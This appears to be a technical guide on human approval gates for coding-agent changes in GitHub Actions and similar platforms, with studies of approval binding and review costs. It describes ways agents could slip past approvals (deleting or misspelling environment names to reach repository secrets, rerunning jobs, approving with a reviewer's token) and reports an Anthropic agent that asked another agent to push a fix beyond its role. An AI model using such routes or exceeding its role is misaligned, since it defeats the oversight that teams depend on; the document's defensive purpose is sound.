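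Reruns are easier to overlook. According to GitHub, a token with write permission for Actions can rerun a job through the API. Suppose an earlier release included the date-repair script, and an agent reruns that deployment because it thinks the release failed. The script would move every late-evening booking a second time, with no new commit or pull request to review. The rerun job still names `production`, so it should need approval again.

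The remaining case is a merged change that nobody examined. The colleague may have clicked "Approve" to be helpful, or an agent may have submitted the approval, as happened 71 times at Bashi. A deployment reviewer gives the team another chance to find the problem before it reaches customers.

The change is already in `main` when the deployment job waits for approval, so rejecting the deployment doesn't remove it. If a colleague merges a new logo the next day, deploying it will also deploy the rejected change, and the reviewer may be thinking only about the logo. Someone has to revert the rejected change before the next release.

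### Where the cloud key is stored

An environment can make a job wait for approval only if the job names that environment. Any other job, such as one in the edited `test.yml`, can still use a cloud key stored for the whole repository. The table below shows what would happen to the tennis deployment if `production` required a reviewer and accepted deployments only from `main`.

| The job | Key stored only in `production` | Key also stored for the whole repository |
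|---|---|---|
| Names `production` and runs from `main` | Waits, then gets the key | Waits, then gets the key |
| Names `production` and runs from `fix-dates` | GitHub refuses it | GitHub refuses it |
| Names no environment, because the agent deleted the line | Starts immediately, but can't log in to the cloud | Starts immediately and deploys |
| Names `prodution` by mistake | Starts immediately, but can't log in to the cloud | Starts immediately and deploys |

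The last row holds because when a workflow names an environment that doesn't exist, GitHub creates it with no rules and no secrets. Anyone who can edit a workflow can therefore create an environment, but only an administrator can configure it.

The team should move the key into `production` and delete every copy stored at the repository or organization level. It should also replace the key, since a job may have read the old one. It should do the same with the production database password, which the repair script needs but Terraform doesn't.

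A developer whose job fails for lack of a key could accidentally undo this work by adding the key back at the repository level. This is possible because everyone with write access can manage secrets. GitHub said in its March 2026 roadmap that it planned to change this, but the risk remains in each repository until the change reaches it.

#### Branch rules and pull requests

Since December 2025, when a `pull_request` workflow tries to use an environment, GitHub has checked the environment's branch rule against a temporary reference such as `refs/pull/57/merge`, which combines the pull request with its target branch. A rule that allows only `main` therefore stops the agent's pull request from using the `production` environment.

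When `pull_request_target` triggers a job, GitHub checks the branch rule against the default branch, so the job passes even if the rule allows only `main`. If that job downloads and runs the agent's code, the code can use the production key. A required reviewer would still have to approve the job first, but a team relying on the branch rule alone would have no protection.

Some teams deliberately deploy from pull requests. Publica.la's *Deploy Approval Pattern*, one company's engineering notes, uses required reviewers to add a deployment button to a workflow run, which developers can open from the pull request's checks. A team that does this while restricting deployments by branch has to allow `refs/pull/*/merge`, which matches every pull request. It's safer to allow that ref pattern only in a separate test environment.

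#### Self-hosted runners

A self-hosted runner is a CI machine that the team operates itself. GitHub warns that jobs on these machines don't run in an isolated container, even if they use an environment. It advises teams to protect environment secrets as carefully as any other secrets.

Suppose the tennis team uses one server for both `test.yml` and `deploy.yml`. A test in the agent's pull request could leave a program running on the server. When a reviewer approves a deployment two days later, the job receives the cloud key there, and the program might be able to read it even though the approval worked as intended. The team could instead run deployments on a separate machine or use a new machine for each job.

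### Who counts as having started the deployment?

The self-review setting is meant to ensure that a second person approves the deployment. It's clear who can't approve when one developer writes a change, merges it and starts the deployment, but it can be less clear with a coding agent, because a different account may take each step.

GitHub's pages on environments describe the excluded person as the user who initiated the deployment or triggered the run, while its API reference describes them as "a user who created the job". *Actions*, GitHub's announcement of the setting, refers to the user who triggered the run. None of these descriptions includes the author of the commit, the person who asked an agent to write it or the person who approved the merge.

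Suppose a developer asks Copilot for the date fix, a colleague approves it, and the developer puts it in the merge queue. The queue merges the change, which starts `deploy.yml`. Since June 2023, GitHub has attributed these merges to `github-merge-queue[bot]` in push events, according to GitHub's *Merges by pull request merge queue* (2023), so the bot presumably counts as the initiator. Excluding the bot doesn't stop any person from approving, so the developer who requested and queued the change could also approve its deployment.

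Other ways of starting the deployment would probably have the following results.

| What starts `deploy.yml` | Likely initiator | Who can't approve |
|---|---|---|
| A person merges Copilot's pull request by hand | That person | That person, but the developer who asked for the change still can |
| An agent merges with a developer's credentials | The developer | The developer, who may not know about the merge |
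| A merge queue | The queue's bot | No person |
| A release bot starts the workflow with its own account | The bot | No person |
| Auto-merge | Unclear, perhaps the person who turned it on | Unclear |
| A colleague reruns a failed deployment | Unclear | The first initiator, the colleague or both |

GitHub records two users for each run but doesn't specify which one the self-review setting checks, so the setting's effect on reruns is uncertain. GitHub's *Available contexts* defines `github.actor` as the user who triggered the original run and `github.triggering_actor` as the user who started the current one. GitHub's *Differentiating triggering actor from executing actor* (2022) introduced the rule that a rerun has the original user's permissions. If the self-review setting checks only `github.actor`, a colleague could rerun a deployment and then approve it alone.

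When a bot starts the run, one reviewer approves the deployment, and that reviewer may have initiated the change. GitHub's claim that the setting ensures deployments are "always reviewed by more than one person" is therefore too strong, at least in this case.

The tennis team can test how its repository behaves with a workflow that names a test environment and only prints one line. The members would start it in each way they start real deployments and see who can approve it. If the queue's bot counts as the initiator, the team can agree that whoever asked an agent for a change lets someone else approve its deployment, though GitHub won't enforce that.

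The setting can also leave nobody to approve a deployment. If the only listed reviewer merges the change, the team has to wait or use the administrator bypass. A developer working alone has to leave the setting off, but approving their own deployments still gives them a pause before release, provided the agent can't approve them too.

#### Approving with a token

A required reviewer can approve or reject a waiting deployment through GitHub's API instead of the website, using an access token, according to a copy of the API reference published by aprovanlabs. An agent with that reviewer's token could also approve the deployment, and the approval would appear under the reviewer's name.

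When GitHub automatically holds a suspicious run, it accepts approval only through an authenticated web session, so a stolen token isn't enough to approve the run (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's documentation on environments doesn't describe a way to require this for ordinary deployments. Like merge approvers, required reviewers therefore need to keep their logins off the machines where agents run.

### What the reviewer sees

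The reviewer starts on the workflow run's page, which has the logs of any finished jobs. The approval window shows the environments to select and a comment box. GitHub's instructions for reviewers don't include reading the diff or a dry-run plan, and someone who trusts the merge review could approve in a few seconds.

Before approving a deployment job, the reviewer needs to know what it will change in production. The last merge doesn't show this if earlier changes are still waiting to be deployed or someone rejected a previous deployment, so the comparison should start from the version customers are using now.

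The tennis team could have one job prepare this information and another deploy:

```yaml
jobs:
  prepare:
    environment: production-read
    steps:
      # (setup steps omitted)
      - run: |
          git diff --stat deployed HEAD >> "$GITHUB_STEP_SUMMARY"
          terraform plan -input=false -out=tfplan
          terraform show -no-color tfplan >> "$GITHUB_STEP_SUMMARY"
  deploy:
    needs: prepare
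    environment: production
    steps:
      # (setup steps and transfer of the saved plan omitted)
      - run: terraform apply -input=false tfplan
      - run: git tag -f deployed && git push -f origin deployed
```

The last step moves a tag (a label for a commit) called `deployed` to each newly released commit. The first job lists every file changed since the tagged commit and posts the list, with the Terraform plan, on the run's page. This job uses a second environment, `production-read`, which accepts only the `main` branch, has no required reviewer and has a read-only cloud key.

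For the agent's original change, the list would include `repair_dates.py` and `deploy.yml` as well as `dates.py`. The reviewer should also ask for the results of a rehearsal of the script, and needs to know whether someone will be available to watch the service after the release.

GitHub's list of deployments can help the team find out what reached production and when, but it may be incomplete. Since March 2026, a job can use an environment's secrets without creating a deployment record if its workflow includes `deployment: false`. The job should still follow the environment's rules, but anyone counting production changes from the list would miss it. According to GitHub, this option doesn't work with custom protection rules, so a team that uses such a rule gets a record every time.

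### Approval before an agent starts

GitHub Agentic Workflows has a setting called `manual-approval` that also uses environments. It could easily be mistaken for a deployment approval, particularly because the example in GitHub's *Triggers* names `production`:

```yaml
on:
  workflow_dispatch:
  manual-approval: production
```

The setting puts the environment on the activation job, which runs before the agent does. The reviewer therefore decides whether the agent may start, before there is a diff to read. This is useful for an agent that is expensive to run or reads sensitive data, but it doesn't hold back the agent's change, which needs its own approvals later.

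The tennis team should create a separate environment for the activation job, with reviewers but no secrets. If the team reused `production`, the job could read the cloud key after approval. GitHub would presumably also record a production deployment each time the agent started, even though nothing had been released.

### Approval on other platforms

GitLab has a similar feature called protected environments. GitLab's *Deployment approvals* differs from GitHub's version on several points:

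| | GitHub | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Private projects | Enterprise plan | Premium or Ultimate plan |
| Approvals needed | One | As many as the team's rules require |
| Person who started the deployment | Can approve unless the team forbids it | Can't approve unless the team allows it |
| After approval | The job starts | Someone has to start the job by hand |

GitLab also shows how many approvals a deployment has, who gave them and who else is eligible. A person who belongs to several approving groups can approve only once, so two required approvals must come from two different accounts.

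In GitLab's *Add approval settings "Prevent approval by MR merge triggerer" for Protect Environment*, a user explained that in some teams the engineering lead who merges changes is also the right person to approve the deployment. By default, GitLab treated the lead as having triggered the deployment, so the lead couldn't approve it. GitLab added the option to allow self-approval in response to this request. Teams whose agents merge through a lead's account should leave that option off, since the same account could otherwise merge a change and approve its release.

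AWS CodePipeline, Amazon's deployment service, lets a team place a manual approval step between two stages. The pipeline pauses at that step until someone with the necessary AWS permission approves or rejects it. The team can attach a note for the approver and a link, for example to a Terraform plan. An agent with that person's AWS credentials could approve the step from the command line.

Argo CD, an open-source tool for deploying to Kubernetes, compares the cluster's live settings with files in a repository. If automatic synchronization is off, a merge doesn't change the cluster until someone clicks "Sync". That person can first review the differences between the cluster and the files. Argo CD also keeps the cluster's credentials out of CI, so an agent that edits a workflow won't find a deployment key there. The team still has to keep agents from using any Argo CD login that can synchronize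 production.

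## What an approval covers when files change afterwards

Someone who approves a deployment has usually looked at one thing, such as a workflow file or a command. The deployment may read dozens of other files, which people and agents can edit after the approval.

Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, gives an example that could easily happen at the tennis service:

1. A reviewer approves `deploy.yml`, which runs `terraform apply`. The approval system records the file's path and its digest, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file's contents change.
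2. Before the run, someone edits `terraform/modules/iam/main.tf`, a file that Terraform loads. The edit lets the deployed application write to a storage bucket.
3. A checker, the program that compares the approval record with what is about to run, computes the digest of `deploy.yml` again. It matches, so the run starts.
4. Terraform grants a permission that the reviewer never saw.

The approval is genuine and the approved file hasn't changed. The person or agent editing the Terraform file needs only ordinary access to it and may not know that anyone has approved a deployment.

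### Four ways to attach an approval

Hossen calls the approved file the entrypoint. The authority set is the entrypoint plus every other repository file the run is configured to read. An approval can be attached, or bound, to these files in four ways.

| Binding | What the approval record contains | When the checker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| One file | The path and digest of one file | That file is unchanged |
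| File set | A set of files and folders, with one digest computed over all of them | Nothing in the set has changed |
| Manifest | The digest of a manifest, a file that lists other files and their digests | The manifest is unchanged and every listed file matches it |
| Commit | The commit's identifier | The automation runs exactly that commit |

Terraform loads every configuration file in a folder, so adding a file can change a deployment even if the existing files stay the same. A file set therefore needs an entry for the folder that covers the names and contents of everything in it.

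#### Soundness and exactness

Hossen calls a binding sound if it covers every file the run is configured to read, including every file in a folder that a tool loads in full. A sound binding is exact if it covers nothing else.

In the paper's notation, *R* is the repository, *t* is the task and *A*(*R*, *t*) is the authority set. If an approval covers the set *S*, then:

- it is sound when *S* ⊇ *A*(*R*, *t*), meaning that *S* contains the whole authority set
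- it is exact when *S* = *A*(*R*, *t*).

An approval of one file is sound only if the run reads no other file in the repository. Otherwise, another file could change and affect the run without a new approval. An approval of a commit is sound for every task, but unless the run reads the whole repository, it also requires a new approval after changes to files the run never reads.

An unsound approval can let a dangerous change through, while one that is sound but not exact only makes people approve again unnecessarily. Zhu and Wang (2026) make the same point about the files and services that an agent's add-ons depend on in *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*. A team that isn't sure whether a run reads a file should therefore include it in what the approval covers.

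An approval can be sound without anyone having read the files carefully. For example, a sound approval of 44 files shows that all 44 are unchanged, even if the reviewer opened only one.

### Three files and five later edits

Suppose the tennis deployment reads three files. `deploy.yml` runs Terraform in the `terraform/` folder, where `main.tf` loads `modules/iam/main.tf`. The file set covers these files and both Terraform folders, but the manifest lists only the files.

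| Edit after the approval | One file (`deploy.yml`) | File set | Manifest | Commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new step in `deploy.yml` | Ends | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| A larger server in `terraform/main.tf` | Survives | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| A wider permission in `modules/iam/main.tf` | Survives | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| A new file, `terraform/extra.tf` | Survives | Ends | Survives | Ends |
| A corrected typo in the main `README.md` | Survives | Survives | Survives | Ends |

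In the last column, "Ends" means the approval doesn't cover the new version. The automation can still run the version the reviewer approved.

The one-file approval stays valid after three edits that would change the deployment. The manifest doesn't cover one of these edits because nobody listed the folder. Only the commit approval ends because of the typo, which doesn't affect the deployment.

Hossen tested the first two kinds of binding with a similar set of three files: a workflow, a script it runs and a permissions file the script reads. After the approval, Hossen added `admin` to the permissions. The one-file check accepted the change and the command ran with the new permission, but the file-set check blocked the command.

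Hossen also edited local copies of two public repositories. One edit gave a cloud role write access to storage, and the other lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. Neither edit changed the approved file, so the one-file check accepted both.

### How often the approved file stays the same

To measure how often this happens in ordinary development, Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories. Of these, 542 changed at least one file in the authority set, and 296 of those (54.6 percent) did not change the approved file. Resampling the repositories gave a 95 percent interval of 35.6 to 70.6 percent, so the share is quite uncertain.

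It also depended heavily on what the approved file led to.

| What the other files determine | Commits that changed the authority set | Approved file unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| What a release deploys, and with which settings | 184 | 145 |
| Cloud roles, permissions and access rules | 102 | 56 |
| What goes into a published package | 81 | 46 |
| Steps that workflows share | 131 | 41 |
| Decisions by an automatic policy | 20 | 7 |
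| Workflows that a script generates | 24 | 1 |

The tennis deployment resembles the first two rows. The same problem affects review rules that name particular files. If a team's `CODEOWNERS` file had listed only the approved workflow or script, a code owner would have had to review 246 of the 542 commits. The tennis team's list also includes `*.tf` and `/scripts/`, which would catch many of the others.

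An approval bound to the full authority set would have needed renewing on 542 of 5,251 commits, about one in ten. The rate varied from 20 of 1,034 commits for policy decisions to 131 of 277 for shared workflow steps, where being asked again on nearly half of commits could soon become tiresome.

#### A small, hand-audited sample

Three repositories supplied 203 of the 296 commits, and one of them supplied 130. Excluding that repository lowers the share from 54.6 to 43.6 percent.

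Hossen searched GitHub for workflows and other files that depend on additional files, so the sample can't show how common such arrangements are. Hossen excluded ten of the 30 cases chosen for a hand audit, seven of them because the list of files couldn't be completed. The study also applied each repository's list to its older commits, matching files by their current names, so it could miss files renamed since then.

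A commit counts even if it only corrects a comment, so a reviewer wouldn't have wanted to see all 296. The commits were also made over months or years, whereas a deployment may start a minute after its approval, so the figures matter most for approvals that last a long time.

### Why the checker shouldn't take the list from the agent

The audit corrected 12 of the 20 lists that Hossen kept, so listing the files is hard even for someone working carefully. A coding agent might seem well suited to the task, since it has read the repository and often already describes the action a person approves.

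In June 2026, Hossen tested Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent had to write an approval record for each of four tasks: a Terraform deployment, a deployment with Helm (a tool that installs software on Kubernetes), a policy decision and a workflow step that needed only one file. Each agent did each task eight times from identical files and instructions. Hossen discarded two runs in which the agent had read a folder containing an earlier reference list, which left 62 runs.

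The agents computed the digest correctly in 61 of the 62 records, and 59 records covered every file that Hossen's audit had identified. But only 24 covered those files and no others. Most of the others included whole folders, which is reasonable for Helm because Helm itself loads a whole folder. Counting the Helm records as exact raises the number of exact records from 24 to 40.

The Terraform results were less consistent. Codex chose the same 43 files in all eight runs, while Claude Code chose four different sets. Two of Claude Code's records covered five workflow files and none of the 42 Terraform files, although it mentioned in the accompanying summaries that the workflow used Terraform.

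A checker that relied on either of those two records would have accepted any later change to the Terraform files. The digests were correct for the files they covered, but neither record showed that others were missing. A printed list of files would help only a reviewer who already knew which files should be on it.

Hossen also asked the agents to report when a record with room for only one file wasn't enough. They did so in 44 of 48 runs on the three larger tasks, but also in 15 of 16 runs on the task that needed only one file, so a checker couldn't use that warning to decide which approvals need a longer list.

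These were older models, and Codex ran with its reasoning turned off, so current agents would probably do better. A more capable agent could still leave out a file, perhaps because of planted instructions. UT Austin course slides on approvals for unattended agents advise checking what actually happened, because "the agent's own report is not evidence."

#### Better sources for the list

Hossen recommends that the checker compute the digest itself and get the list from a source it can verify. The deployment tool is one such source. For example, a saved Terraform plan contains the configuration Terraform used to make it, so later edits to the configuration files don't affect what Terraform applies from that plan.

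A team can also write a manifest and have people review it like any other file, but few projects are likely to have a suitable one already. Zhu and Wang checked 549 public agent skills, folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The format doesn't require a field for dependencies, and none of the skills had one. Of the 526 skills that came with extra files, only 21 listed all of them.

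The simplest option is to cover whole folders. The tennis team could list `.github/workflows/` and `terraform/`, though this would require some unnecessary approvals when someone edits a note in either folder. The team would also have to look for files stored elsewhere. In two of the three larger tasks that Hossen gave the agents, one necessary file was outside the main folders.

An agent's list is still useful to compare with the team's manifest. If the list includes a script that the manifest lacks, someone should find out whether the deployment reads that script.

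Whatever the source of the list, the automation has to run the same files the checker examined. Otherwise someone could change a file between the check and the run. Copying the files to a separate folder, checking the copy and running from it would prevent this.

### When approving a commit is enough

For a single deployment, running exactly the approved commit is usually the best solution, because nobody has to list any files. This is easy in GitHub Actions, where each run records which commit triggered it and the standard checkout step downloads that commit unless the workflow specifies another version. If the tennis deployment waits for approval over a weekend, later commits to `main` don't change what it will deploy.

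A team can lose this protection by naming a branch in the checkout step:

```yaml
- uses: actions/checkout@v7
  with:
    ref: main
```

Suppose the date fix is waiting for approval on Friday and a colleague merges a new booking form on Saturday. When the reviewer approves the date fix on Monday, the job downloads the latest `main` and deploys the form too. GitHub advises using a fixed commit in jobs that wait for an environment's approval. The team could delete the `ref` line or change it to `${{ github.sha }}`, the commit that triggered the run.

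A team can apply the same idea before a merge by having GitHub dismiss approvals after new commits. It can also save a snapshot of an agent's uncommitted files and run the code from it, though any later edit then needs a new approval.

#### What a commit doesn't fix

A commit records only the files in the repository. If `requirements.txt` doesn't specify exact versions, the same commit could install different packages on Monday than it did on Friday. Actions from other repositories and the software on the CI machine can change too. The team can specify exact versions of the packages and actions it uses.

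Zhu and Wang propose ClosureBound, a broader binding for agent skills that covers packages, AI models and online services as well as files. It checks all of them again just before an action takes effect. They have tested a small reference version on prepared cases, not with working agents. Even a full version would depend on what each service reported about itself, because a service can change while its address stays the same.

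The data a deployment acts on can also change. GitHub reruns a workflow from its original commit, so approving that commit wouldn't stop a rerun from repeating the date repair.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that could prevent this. It ties an approval to a particular result and to the state of the data beforehand, and lets the automation use the approval only once. In the paper's example, an approval to pay an invoice no longer allows the payment once the vendor is blocked. For the tennis service, an approval could allow the script to move 412 particular bookings once, and a rerun would need another approval.

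### Standing permissions

A standing permission lets an agent repeat an action without asking each time. When Claude Code asks to run a command, the developer can often choose "Yes, and don't ask again." According to Anthropic, this saves a rule that applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository. Codex has a similar option. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that Codex saves the permission in the developer's home folder and then runs matching commands outside its sandbox without asking.

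Both products match the text of the command and don't record the contents of any file. Suppose a developer permits `python scripts/seed.py`, which fills a preview database with invented bookings. A month later, an agent edits the script to use a different database. The command is still the same, so the old permission covers the edited script.

Binding the permission to a commit would defeat its purpose, because the permission would end at the next commit. Agents also run commands on uncommitted files, so a command may read content that isn't in any commit.

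Tying an approval to the files a command reads, so that it expires when any of them changes, could work for some commands. A deployment command reads a fairly stable set of files, and a person has good reason to look again when one changes. But a test command reads the code and tests that the agent is editing, so the agent would have to ask again after almost every edit, and the developer would probably start approving without looking. For tests, a sandbox that limits what the command can reach, whatever the files contain, makes more sense.

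#### How much a permission covers

A permission can cover one exact command, every command with the same prefix, or everything a tool can do. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a guide to building the programs that run agents, compares these options. Broader permissions mean fewer interruptions but cover commands the developer may not have considered. Codex may suggest a command prefix to permit, and OpenAI tells developers to review it carefully before accepting.

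Joshi recommends showing what a permission covers before saving it, and storing it where the agent can't edit it. Commands that run outside the sandbox would need an exact match, so even an added space would lead to a new request. Joshi's advice comes mainly from building one such program and testing ten others by hand. An exact match would not have helped with `seed.py`, because the script changed but the command did not.

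Codex and Google's Gemini CLI check for changes, but only to hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in an agent's work. OpenAI says Codex records a hash, or digest, of each approved hook's definition and skips the hook if the definition changes. Google's *Gemini CLI hooks* describes a warning when a hook's name or command changes.

If a hook runs a separate script, someone could change the script without changing the hook's definition. Joshi lists this as an unsolved problem. Since a security fix in March 2026, the agent program OpenClaw has refused certain commands unless the approval covers the one script they run, according to Hossen. That script may still read other files.

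#### Keeping deployment commands out

The tennis team can avoid most of this by never giving an agent standing permission to deploy. Claude Code lets a team share a rule that requires a prompt:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "ask": ["Bash(terraform apply *)"]
  }
}
```

This rule takes priority over any permission a developer has saved for the same command. But Anthropic warns that such rules may not match a command written in an unusual form, so the team should still make sure the agent can't access the production cloud key.

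## What the approvals cost and what they catch

If a person has to approve the tests, the merge and the deployment, a date fix can wait three times before it reaches customers. Studies of agents' pull requests give a fair idea of how long merges take, but they provide much less evidence on the other two waits or on how much damage approvals prevent.

### The delay when a change touches deployment files

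Soualhi and Suleiman examined whether an agent's change takes longer to merge when it includes deployment files as well as application code. They paired each of these mixed changes with an application-only change by the same agent that touched a similar number of application files. Mixed changes tend to be larger, so comparing them with all other changes would exaggerate the delay. The paired changes also had to match in their group of programming languages, the kind of code they affected (such as a website's front end) and whether they included tests.

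Matching produced 687 pairs from AIDev v5 and 80 from MOSAIC-3M, two collections of public pull requests. In AIDev, about 30 percent of the mixed changes had no close match because they touched too many files. The results therefore apply best to changes of ordinary size.

| | AIDev v5 | MOSAIC-3M |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to merge, application only | 3.47 hours | 2.93 hours |
| Median time to merge, mixed | 16.60 hours | 2.21 hours |
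| Formally reviewed, application only | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Formally reviewed, mixed | 53.1% | 36.2% |
| Mixed changes merged with no outside review or comment | 43.1% | 56.2% |

In AIDev, the median time for mixed changes was 13.13 hours longer. In a regression that also adjusted for the number of lines changed and the repository's popularity, mixed changes took an estimated 3.24 times as long. The study's abstract reports this delay for reviewed changes, but both figures cover all 687 pairs, reviewed or not.

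The median difference within pairs was much smaller, with the mixed change taking 0.84 hours (about 50 minutes) longer to merge than its application-only partner. Some mixed changes waited for days, but editing a workflow doesn't always delay a merge by half a day.

MOSAIC-3M showed no significant delay. The sample was small, but the 95 percent interval of 0.38 to 1.67 times as long excludes AIDev's estimate of 3.24. Soualhi and Suleiman suggest the results differ because a larger share of MOSAIC changes merged without review. The mix of agents may also explain some of the difference. Copilot and Codex wrote about three-quarters of the mixed changes in AIDev, while Claude Code and Devin wrote about three-quarters of those in MOSAIC.

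The delay in AIDev also depended on the type of file. Changes to CI files, like the `deploy.yml` that the agent edited, took 3.83 times as long to merge, and changes to Terraform and similar files took 2.73 times as long. Automation scripts and container definitions had no clear effect on merge time, although scripts attracted the most discussion.

Mixed changes that merged with no outside review or comment took a median of about 26 minutes in AIDev and 31 minutes in MOSAIC. When a maintainer stepped in, the median was 49.80 hours in AIDev and 15.59 hours in MOSAIC. Maintainers probably step in most often when a change needs work, and the hours include nights, test runs and corrections, so the difference doesn't measure the time that review itself adds. The study covers only merged pull requests, so it leaves out any dangerous changes that reviewers rejected.

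#### Less review for agents

Among contributors with no formal connection to a repository, agents had their changes reviewed less often than people did. In MOSAIC, 82.7 percent of these people's merged pull requests had an outside review, compared with 63.6 percent of the agents'. After adjusting for size, tests and popularity, Soualhi and Suleiman estimated that the odds of review were 63.7 percent lower for agents.

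The odds of review, meaning the number of reviewed changes divided by the number of unreviewed ones, were about 4.8 to 1 for people's changes and about 1.7 to 1 for agents'. The share of changes that got a review was 19 percentage points lower for agents, a much smaller gap than "63.7 percent lower" might suggest. The comparison covers all kinds of changes, including those that touch no deployment files.

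Part of this gap may come from how GitHub labels accounts. An agent with its own bot account could look like an outside contributor even if a maintainer started the agent and read its work before merging.

It's also unclear whether deployment files make maintainers more careful with agents. Agents' pull requests that added these files were reviewed more often in AIDev and less often in MOSAIC. For people's pull requests, the review rate hardly changed, from 72.2 to 73.4 percent. All the pull requests date from June and July 2025, when agents were much weaker and fewer teams used AI reviewers, so today's rates could be quite different.

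### Ten months of Copilot in dotnet/runtime

Microsoft has published a longer record from a single project, `dotnet/runtime`. This repository contains the core of .NET, the software that runs programs written in C# and other languages. Between May 19, 2025 and March 22, 2026, maintainers asked Copilot cloud agent for 878 pull requests. They merged 535 of them. Another 253 were closed without being merged, and 90 were still open.

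Microsoft reports a success rate of 67.9 percent, not counting open pull requests. The choice of denominator matters even more when Microsoft compares pull requests that a person helped write with those Copilot wrote alone.

| Copilot's pull requests | Merged | Share of those merged or closed | Share of all opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 535 | 67.9% of 788 | 60.9% of 878 |
| With commits from a person | 280 | 86.2% of 325 | 70.7% of 396 |
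| Without commits from a person | 255 | 55.1% of 463 | 52.9% of 482 |

Of the 90 open pull requests, 71 had commits from a person. Including the open pull requests narrows the gap between the last two rows from 31 percentage points to 18. Even the smaller gap doesn't show that human commits got changes merged, because people are more likely to work on a change they want to keep.

Microsoft also says that, excluding closures that weren't Copilot's fault, only 83 of 658 pull requests were closed because of a real problem with Copilot's work. Subtracting the exclusions it lists would leave 664 pull requests, not 658, but the share is about 13 percent either way.

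#### Waiting for a reviewer

The largest group of closed pull requests was 112 drafts that nobody reviewed. The repository closes drafts automatically after 30 days without activity. Without those 112, maintainers merged 79 percent of the pull requests that were no longer open. (Microsoft used Claude Opus 4.6 to sort the closures by cause, so the count is approximate.)

For example, on a flight in January 2026, one developer opened nine Copilot pull requests from a phone, some of them complicated. The developer estimated that each needed 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, so a few hours of typing had created up to nine hours of work for colleagues. A week later, three of the pull requests were still open, partly because reviewers hadn't reached them despite the developer's reminders.

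The median Copilot pull request took about two days to merge, and the average was just over a week. Ten people wrote 61 percent of the comments on Copilot's pull requests, so every agent's work could slow if one or two of them took a holiday.

Microsoft gives no separate figure for how long test runs waited for approval, and GitHub gave none when it announced the setting that skips this step.

Copilot's first weeks at `dotnet/runtime` do suggest that maintainers merge fewer of an agent's pull requests when it can't test its work. A firewall blocked the packages Copilot needed to build .NET, and the repository had no build instructions. Maintainers merged 38.1 percent of the decided pull requests from before they began fixing these problems, and 69 percent of later ones. The earlier figure is based on at most a couple of dozen pull requests, and the models also improved in the meantime. Still,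 a team that holds CI for approval should make sure the agent can build and test in its own environment.

### What reviewers catch

We can't tell from Microsoft's data how many harmful changes reviewers stop and how many they miss, because every merged Copilot change had a reviewer and there is no similar group without one to compare them with.

Maintainers often discussed and edited Copilot's pull requests before merging them. Merged Copilot pull requests had a median of 10 comments, compared with 7 for people's. Maintainers added their own commits to 52 percent of Copilot's merged changes, while only 10 percent of people's merged changes had commits from someone else. About 45 percent of the human comments on merged Copilot changes suggested specific edits to the code, and fewer than 2 percent questioned the overall approach. The comment counts don't measure how many defects reviewers caught,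 because a suggestion to rename a function counts the same as one that prevents a crash.

In one pull request, a reviewer caught a problem that passing tests would have hidden. An issue proposed that .NET reject certain search patterns it had been accepting. Copilot made the change neatly and updated the tests to match. The reviewer read the edited tests, realized that they recorded a deliberate design decision, and closed both the pull request and the issue.

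Microsoft warns that Copilot can also write tests that treat an existing bug as correct behavior. Nearly two-thirds of the lines in its merged changes were test code. A reviewer who skips the tests because they pass could miss this mistake.

Developers reverted 3 of the 535 merged Copilot changes (0.6 percent) and 33 of the 4,251 other merged changes (0.8 percent). These rates are too close to show a difference. They suggest that Copilot's changes were no worse than people's after careful review, though developers also gave Copilot more limited tasks.

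#### Evidence from Anthropic and Intercom

Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes a case in which a human approval stopped an agent from exceeding its role. Anthropic has an agent that investigates production alerts but can't deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude agent on Slack, one that could write code, and asked it to push a fix. Neither agent's instructions had prevented the attempt, but a human review step caught it.

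Most of Clinton's other evidence is about AI reviewers. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that got substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent as the company gained confidence in its reviewing agents, which now have to prove each finding. Anthropic also estimates that its current automatic checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which is useful but means about two-thirds would have passed.

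Clinton also cites Intercom, which makes customer-service software and approves 19 percent of its pull requests automatically. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35 percent. Automatic approval didn't ruin Intercom's reliability, but the figures can't show whether it helped.

Anthropic now sells a service of this kind, called Claude Ship. Kobie (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* that it can review pull requests, fix problems and approve changes. Anthropic warns that the service may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues."

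#### Formal approval before coding agents

People were asking whether approvals prevent failures before coding agents existed. DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, studied the question through surveys. In its 2019 report, companies that required a senior manager or a committee outside the team to approve changes were 2.6 times as likely to be among the slowest and least reliable at delivering software. DORA found no evidence that these approvals were associated with fewer failed changes.

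Companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up such committees, so the surveys don't prove that approval made things worse. DORA also recommended review by colleagues, which is much closer to the tennis team's merge rule than to a weekly committee.

### A simple calculation

A team can weigh an approval by comparing the work it costs with the damage it is likely to prevent. The cost for each change is

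*n* × (*r* + *k* × *w*)

where *n* is the number of approvals, *r* is the hours an approver spends reading, *w* is the hours the change waits for each approval, and *k* is the work the team loses for each hour of waiting. If the developer and the agent can easily do something else, *k* is close to zero.

The expected damage avoided is

*p* × *q* × *D*

where *p* is the chance that the change would cause a harmful run, *q* is the chance that an approver notices in time, and *D* is the damage, measured in hours of work to put it right.

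Here are two changes to the tennis service, each with one approval before the merge. One corrects a typo in the user guide, and the other gives the application permission to write to a storage bucket. The numbers are invented.

| | Documentation fix | Permissions change |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time, *r* | 0.05 hours (3 minutes) | 0.5 hours |
| Waiting time, *w* | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Work lost per hour of waiting, *k* | 0.05 hours | 0.05 hours |
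| Chance of a harmful run, *p* | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Chance the approver notices, *q* | 50% | 50% |
| Damage, *D* | 40 hours | 400 hours |
| **Cost of the approval** | **0.25 hours** | **0.7 hours** |
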